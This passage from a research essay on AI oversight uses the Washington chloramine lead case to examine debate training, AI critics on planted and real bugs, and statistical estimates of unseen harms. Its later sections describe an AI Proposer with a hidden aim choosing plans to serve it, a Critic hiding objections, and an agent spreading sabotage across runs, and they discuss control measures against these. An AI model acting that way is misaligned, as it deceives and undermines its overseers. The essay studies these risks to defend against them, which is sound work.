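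Neither the Critic nor the Proposer clearly improved. The small Critic's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The small Proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. With the larger models, the Proposer's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The Critic gave nearly every probability as close to 50 percent, although it had access to the passage.

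Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory do not guarantee that models can learn from them, and they call the failure structural. But the limitations they list could also explain it more simply. The models were small, the debates were shallow, the Oracle's answers were noisy, and nothing directly taught the Proposer to split claims sensibly. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds of training.

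They also write in their abstract that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But the Proposer hardly changed, so it cannot have learned much exploitation, and they did not test debates with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment also departed from the protocol by rewarding the Critic for matching the Oracle's answers, whereas in the theory the Critic plays against the Proposer. To train a Critic this way to find side effects, somebody would have to supply those answers, including answers about harms that nobody has recognised.

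### Critics tested on planted flaws

Researchers have learned more about AI critics by testing them outside debates. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied models that criticise their own work to help human evaluators, and distinguished a model's ability to produce good work from its ability to recognise flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had people insert bugs into code and then rate critiques of it. Long critiques with many points tended to score better for catching bugs, so the researchers rated nitpicks and reports of nonexistent bugs separately. Reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring errors, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). The critics also reported nonexistent bugs, though less often when they worked with a person.

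Planted flaws let researchers measure recall, because they know what there is to find. Four tests from 2026 cover different kinds of work:

- In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model had to find a flaw in a medical prediction program by querying it. One kind of flaw reversed the effect of a risk factor.
- *MedPhysBench* (2026) asks models whether medical physics calculations are correct.
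- *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) plants errors in legal citations. In the hardest cases, the citation names the right case but points to the wrong place in it.
- Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took plans for machine learning experiments from published papers and rewrote about 2 percent of the text, which typically ran to about 1,050 words, to make the experiment unsound.

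| Test | Planted flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models* | 69 of 72 runs (96%) | Successful runs typically listed four problems, including the planted one |
| *MedPhysBench*, five best models | At least 96.7% | At most 4% |
| *Is this Citation on Point?*, hardest cases | 36.5–60.6% in one collection, 51.5–82.7% in another | Higher recall came with more false alarms |
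| Ebadian and colleagues, each plan scored alone | Best model scored the sound version higher in 68.8% of pairs (50% by chance) | No rate, since the test compares scores |

The high scores come from tasks where the critic has something definite to check. Most of the errors in *MedPhysBench* were also large, and half of the calculations contained an error. If one calculation in 1,000 were wrong, a critic with a 4 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 40 false alarms for each real error.

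The experiment plans are the closest of the four to the chloramine plan. When Ebadian and colleagues showed the sound and flawed versions side by side, the best single model that answered every item scored 77.9 percent. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the sound version in both orders of presentation, which happens 25 percent of the time by chance. Human reviewers judged about 86 percent of the planted flaws valid, so some of the apparent failures may be due to faulty questions.

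On a harder subset, two models did better when told that one version contained a flaw, and even better when told what kind. A Critic looking for an unknown side effect gets neither hint. The models also often noticed the altered detail and then excused it as standard practice. A Critic could have excused the Aqueduct's assumption about Pb(II) crusts in the same way.

### Bugs that nobody planted

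Planted flaws may differ from the ones people make by accident. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 proposed changes to open-source software in which people had found real bugs. The AI reviewers saw each change and its description but weren't told that there was a bug. The best reviewer caught 71.9 percent of the bugs in its first five comments, up from a best score of 47.7 percent by an older model five months earlier.

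A software change with a bug resembles a plan whose description leaves out a side effect. For about half of the changes, people found the bug only after adopting the change. The best reviewer caught 64.2 percent of these bugs and 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before adoption. Scores fell by up to 25.5 percent on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

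This test measures how often reviewers find the one known bug in each change, and the limit of five comments keeps them from scoring well by listing everything. It does not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms. Prompts that encouraged the reviewers to explore raised the score by up to 5.8 percent and added 10 percent to the cost. Using several agents raised the score by 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost. So at least part of the weakness comes from how much critics search by default, which developers can change without new training.

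An open-ended search is much harder to score. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the bugs in 20 entire software projects. Since nobody knows all the bugs in a project, the researchers compared the agents' reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that examined a whole project at once found fewer than 1 percent of these. When agents received a few files at a time, the best run found 20.8 percent.

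No more than 8.1 percent of any agent's reports matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, but when a panel of AI judges examined a sample of the unmatched reports, it confirmed 84 percent as real bugs. The agents mostly found different bugs from the ones people fixed, reporting more local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, and fewer cases where a program failed to handle some kind of input.

Agents that found more of the bugs the maintainers had fixed did so mainly by reporting more bugs overall, and their precision hardly changed. The bugs reported in repeated runs of one model also overlapped with each other far more than with the maintainers' fixes. Extra copies of the same Critic would therefore be a poor substitute for a Critic that searches differently.

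### Warnings about consequences

Few experiments test how well AI systems predict a plan's side effects. The closest is *PPCR-IM* (2026), which describes a system that traces the consequences of public policies and names the social statistics they are likely to affect, such as unemployment or public debt. Across 1,027 policies, the system found 60.3 percent of the relevant statistics that governments had overlooked. GPT-5.1, working directly from the policy text, found 35.2 percent, and another model found 29.1 percent.

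The comparison suggests that tracing causes step by step helps a critic find more. But experts decided which statistics were relevant, so a system could not get credit for finding an effect the experts had missed. None of the three measures in *PPCR-IM* counts false alarms.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares a model's answers before and after a change, proposes descriptions of the difference and tests each one on new answers. In tests with 36 different planted personality changes, the method recovered the planted change in every run. It also limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent. But it needs answers from the changed model, so it can find side effects only after the change is made, like sampling taps after the switch to chloramine.

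Surprising effects are the hardest to predict. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings about the effects of policies and found that the models systematically failed when the result was counter-intuitive. The release of lead in Washington was also counter-intuitive.

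## Weaker assurances about harms not yet found

A full search for a plan's side effects usually takes too long, and a Critic can miss harms that it could have found. Someone approving a plan may still be able to estimate how much the search missed, or introduce the plan in a way that limits the damage from any harms it missed.

### Two critics and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on lists of harms. Suppose two critics examine a plan separately. The first finds 20 harms, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's harms. If it also found half of all the harms, the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different harms, which leaves 5 that neither critic found.

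In general, if the critics find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> harms, with *m* found by both, the estimated total is *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*. Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, and according to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections.

The estimate assumes that the critics work independently and that no harm is much easier to find than another. Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same harm. If the Judge matched only 5 of the 10 shared harms, the estimate would double to 60. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method that does not require matching the lists. But the method needs data on at least two items, and it estimates the average number of defects per item, which wouldn't help someone who has to approve one particular plan.

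Some harms are harder to find than others, and this makes the estimate too low. Suppose a plan has 20 obvious harms and 20 obscure ones, and each critic finds 80 percent of the obvious harms and 10 percent of the obscure ones. On average, each critic finds 18 harms, and 13 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 25. The two lists contain 23 different harms, so only about 2 seem to be missing, when 17 actually are.

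More elaborate versions of the method allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow bugs to differ in difficulty and testers to differ in skill. But two lists are too few for good estimates. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors.

### The chance that the next report is new

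Organisers who have only one Critic can run it many times. Suppose it produces 200 reports, each naming one harm, and 12 harms appear in only one report. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report names a new harm is 12/200, or 6 percent, because 12 of the 200 reports would have named a new harm if they had come after the other 199. At that rate, the next new harm would appear after about 17 more reports on average.

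Software testers can use the same estimate. In *fuzzing*, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to the software. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to a survey of insects in a rainforest, where each input is an insect and each path through the software is a species. He ran a fuzzer on an image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, nothing had crashed, but 447 paths had occurred only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, it was about 0.8 in a million. An input that caused the first crash would count as a new species, so these figures are also upper bounds on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

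In the same way, 6 percent is an upper bound on the chance that the Critic's next report reveals a new grave harm. It does not measure how many harms remain. The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that estimates the number of unseen species from the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 12 harms appeared once and 9 appeared twice, her formula gives about 12<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 9) = 8 unseen harms. But Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that this is only a lower bound. The 6 percent could come from six harms that each have a 1 percent chance of appearing in a report, or from 6,000 harms that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance.

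The estimate can be far too high when discoveries come in clusters. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th test of a program enters a long branch that no earlier test had reached. The number of program elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such element, and 3 of the 100 did, so their estimate is 3 percent. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's. If a single long report had contributed all 12 of the harms seen once, their method would estimate a 0.5 percent chance of another discovery instead of 6 percent.

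A more serious problem for a plan's side effects is that all these figures concern the Critic's next report, not the chance that an unseen harm will happen. A Critic might mention a harm in only one report out of a million even though the plan is certain to cause it.

### Critics with the same blind spot

Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and a Critic has a similar limit. Suppose two copies of a Critic trained on the standard theory of Pb(II) crusts had examined the chloramine plan in October 2000. One names five harms, including the danger to dialysis patients and the death of aquarium fish, and the other names four of the same five. Capture-recapture gives a total of 5 × 4/4 = 5, so nothing seems to be missing. If the same five harms kept recurring in 200 reports, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. Both results would have reassured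 the Aqueduct, even though neither copy could have identified the harm from lead.

In software testing, estimates of the total can be too low even when the total includes only what a fuzzer can reach. Liyanage and colleagues looked at week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, and the amount of code covered clearly leveled off for only one program. Every estimator they tested predicted "false peaks", meaning that the fuzzer went on to cover more code after reaching the predicted maximum.

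One possible reason for the low estimates of reachable code is that modern fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so their chance of finding something new can rise during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates of risk are substantially too low for such fuzzers. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment to test whether learning also explains the low estimates of reachable code. The researchers plan to switch off the learning and to use artificial programs whose true totals they know. A Critic that learns from the Judge's verdicts would change during the search in a similar way.

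Agreement between critics is therefore ambiguous. *Context Engineering* concludes from its own cases that two or three structured reviews catch nearly all defects, because later reviews find little new. But later reviews would also find little new if all the reviewers missed the same defects. Paina and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model mostly report the same bugs, which suggests that this is a real danger with AI critics.

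Organisers can reduce the danger by choosing critics that differ. Suppose a corrosion chemist who doubted the standard theory had named six harms, only two of which were among the AI Critic's five. The estimate would then be 15 harms, with 6 still unseen, which would have been a reason to keep looking in the Aqueduct case. An estimate that many harms remain justifies continuing the search much more strongly than an estimate of none justifies stopping. Organisers can check an estimate of none against the Critic's measured success at finding planted flaws, provided the planted flaws include unfamiliar kinds.

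### The probability of an outcome nobody has seen

Someone who approves a plan may care less about the number of remaining harms than about the chance of a disaster. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that studies AI safety, works on *low-probability estimation*, which aims to put a number on a rare outcome without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem for an AI model *M*. The inputs *x* come from a known distribution *D*, and a formal test *C* returns 1 if the output is of the unwanted kind. The task is to estimate

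Pr<sub>*x*∼*D*</sub>[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1]

The obvious way to estimate the probability of an unwanted output is to try *n* inputs and count the unwanted outputs. If the probability is far below 1/*n*, the count will almost always be zero, so this method cannot distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>.

The Center's researchers tried two other methods on small language models, with a single chosen word or word fragment as the unwanted output. *Importance sampling* draws more of the inputs that make this output likely, then corrects for the bias. *Activation extrapolation* fits a curve to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extends it to more extreme values that have not occurred. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to estimate the chance of a harm without finding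 an example, because importance sampling works by searching for examples.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> by breaking each into a product of larger ones. Suppose one input in ten raises the model's score for the unwanted word above some level, and one in ten of those raises it above a higher level. Six such steps give a probability of one in a million, and each step takes far fewer than a million inputs to estimate. Such small probabilities matter for systems that many people use. An output with a one in a billion chance on each use has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a billion uses.

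For the chloramine plan, *M* would have to be a simulation of the District's water system, and *D* a distribution over temperatures, pH levels and pipe conditions. *C* could test for lead above the federal limit, or for something less specific, such as a rise in illness among residents. The second test would not require anyone to name the cause.

But the simulation has to include the cause. A simulation written in October 2000 would probably have given the pipes Pb(II) crusts and produced a very low probability of a large lead release. A better estimation method would only have calculated that wrong figure more precisely. The engineers' model of the pipes was wrong. Given what was actually in them, the release was likely from the start, rather than a rare event that depended on an unlucky combination of inputs.

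Low-probability estimation is better suited to questions about an AI system itself, such as how often it would recommend poisoning a water supply, because developers can run the actual system. Even then, the estimate comes without an account of the harm, as do the probabilities a Critic states in prover-estimator debate.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

The Aqueduct could have varied the chloramine dose, the starting date and the water's pH, with or without a corrosion inhibitor. Many of these combinations would have met the new limits on by-products. An AI system with a hidden aim could choose whichever of those served that aim, and a Judge who scored only the by-products would have no reason to object.

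Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving call this the exploitable search problem. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), they propose a game that pushes the Proposer to choose at random among the versions that score well:

1. The Critic secretly picks a rule that labels some versions of the plan "evil".
2. The Proposer chooses a version without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label that version evil, the Proposer wins.
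4. If it does, the Critic wins if it can produce a version that scores about as well and isn't evil under the rule. Otherwise, the Proposer wins.

If the Proposer favours one version, the Critic can pick a rule that labels only that version evil. A Proposer with unlimited computation therefore does best by choosing all high-scoring versions equally often. Pfau and Irving also assume that every bad version has a good one nearby with a similar score. Under that assumption, at least half of the Proposer's choices are good.

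Suppose the Aqueduct had ten acceptable versions of its plan, in five pairs whose members differed only in whether they included a corrosion inhibitor. A random choice would have given the District an even chance of getting the inhibitor and whatever protection it provided. This would have been luck, because nobody at the Aqueduct had a hidden aim. If no acceptable version had included an inhibitor, the assumption would have failed and a random choice would not have helped.

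An even chance is also far too low for a decision that could poison a city. Pfau and Irving offer it only as a starting point, and they are mainly concerned with small choices that add up. If a hidden aim requires 20 choices to all go one way, and each is an independent coin toss, the chance of that happening is about one in a million.

A reader objected that the game could make a well-behaved AI system worse. The Critic could reverse its rules and label good versions evil, and the Proposer would then have to choose bad versions about half the time to avoid being predictable. One of the two authors replied that bad versions should be a small share of the acceptable ones, so that a Proposer choosing at random would rarely pick them. He agreed that using the game to prevent every serious harm would require a very strong assumption, and doubted that this assumption holds for hidden flaws in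 software.

The same reader pointed out that some hidden choices are poor work. If an AI system knows about the lead and leaves it out, a report that mentions the lead is better, and debate can reward that report if the Judge can recognise that it is better. Random choice is needed only when people could not recognise the problem even after a good explanation.

The reader preferred to penalise an AI system for departing from what a capable person would do next. This penalty might expose strange choices by a system with a hidden aim, but it would not have prevented the lead release, since capable people wrote the chloramine plan. Pfau and Irving report no experiments. The author who replied said he would be fairly confident in the game if it could make a model trained to write insecure code return to its normal rate of security flaws.

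### When occasional errors are tolerable

If some errors will get through, developers can try to use AI systems only where an error does little damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how a developer might argue for this. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe.

In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent for AI research. Developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection, where the agent works for about 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks. It returns a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. They use debates to assess each of the agent's actions and regularly retrain it on the results. They also hold several debates about the paper and use it only if it passes all of them.

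The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Regular retraining keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim needs exploration guarantees, the sketch's term for evidence that the agent is not avoiding some strategy that training would have rewarded. For example, a Critic might hide an objection from people by never trying it. Nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind. The second claim assumes that obfuscated arguments do not win, that small errors do not change the conclusion, and that human judgements are mostly right. The sketch describes the argument as "not strong with current techniques".

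The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being bad. The chance of sabotage in that run is about one in nine million if sabotage takes ten bad actions, but 63 percent if it takes only one.

Independence matters here because an average of one bad action per run could also mean that the agent took ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. The chance of sabotage would then be one in ten. The sketch therefore relies on isolating each run, so that the agent can't spread a plot over several, and on threat modelling to show that sabotage would take many bad actions.

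More formally, the stakes are low if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause and *k* is the number of decisions before the next retraining. The switch to chloramine was not low-stakes, because a single decision changed the whole city's water. Suppose an AI system wrote 1,000 plans for the Aqueduct and one was harmful. That would be tolerable if the harmful plan was a poor pump schedule, but not if it was the chloramine plan, because retraining the system afterwards would not help residents who had already drunk the lead.

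When one mistake can be catastrophic, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining corrects the agent only after it has made mistakes. The sketch suggests applying something like retraining to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. It also suggests that people may make fewer errors when the consequences are severe, so that the remaining errors would do little harm. Washington is a counterexample, since the experts' mistake about the pipe crusts had severe consequences.

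*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case for paying too little attention to how developers will reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Safety-critical industries use safety cases for that purpose. Doing so for the Aqueduct would have meant planning in advance how to notice a harm and respond to it.

### Introducing chloramine in stages

The Aqueduct could have lowered the stakes by dividing the switch into smaller decisions. If the layout of the mains allowed it, engineers could have sent chloraminated water to one area first and tested its taps every week. Otherwise, they could have dug up some old lead pipes and run the new water through them in a laboratory.

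Suppose the first area had 500 lead service lines, and the engineers stopped after three months because lead was rising. The exposure would have been 1,500 pipe-months (500 lines times three months). The actual exposure was roughly a million pipe-months, because some 23,000 lines carried chloraminated water for most of the nearly 46 months before the whole system received orthophosphate. In ρ*k*, a smaller area reduces ρ, and frequent testing reduces *k*.

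A trial like this could have worked even though nobody had thought of lead dioxide. The engineers would have needed to measure lead, as the law already required, but not to know why it was rising. A staged trial is therefore the most promising of these methods for the chloramine plan. A Critic that could not name the harm could still have helped by recommending a trial and listing what to measure.

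Trials miss harms that are rare, slow or unmeasured. If engineers test 60 homes and find no problem, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 5 percent of similar homes have one. To rule out a problem in one home in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need to test about 3,000. A trial in a small area might include no dialysis patients. Cancers can take decades to appear, so a trial of a few months could not detect them. Some harms arise only at full scale, such as a shortage of plumbers when thousands of households need new pipes at once.

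Stopping a trial also may not undo the harm. When the Aqueduct returned to free chlorine in the spring of 2004, lead fell sharply within weeks at some of the homes tested, but children had already drunk the contaminated water.

Finally, somebody has to set a limit in advance and report the measurements honestly. If the Aqueduct had agreed to stop at the federal limit of 15 micrograms per litre, the switch would have gone ahead based on the utility's figure of 8 for the year to June 2001, but not based on the 36 that EPA calculated with the missing samples.
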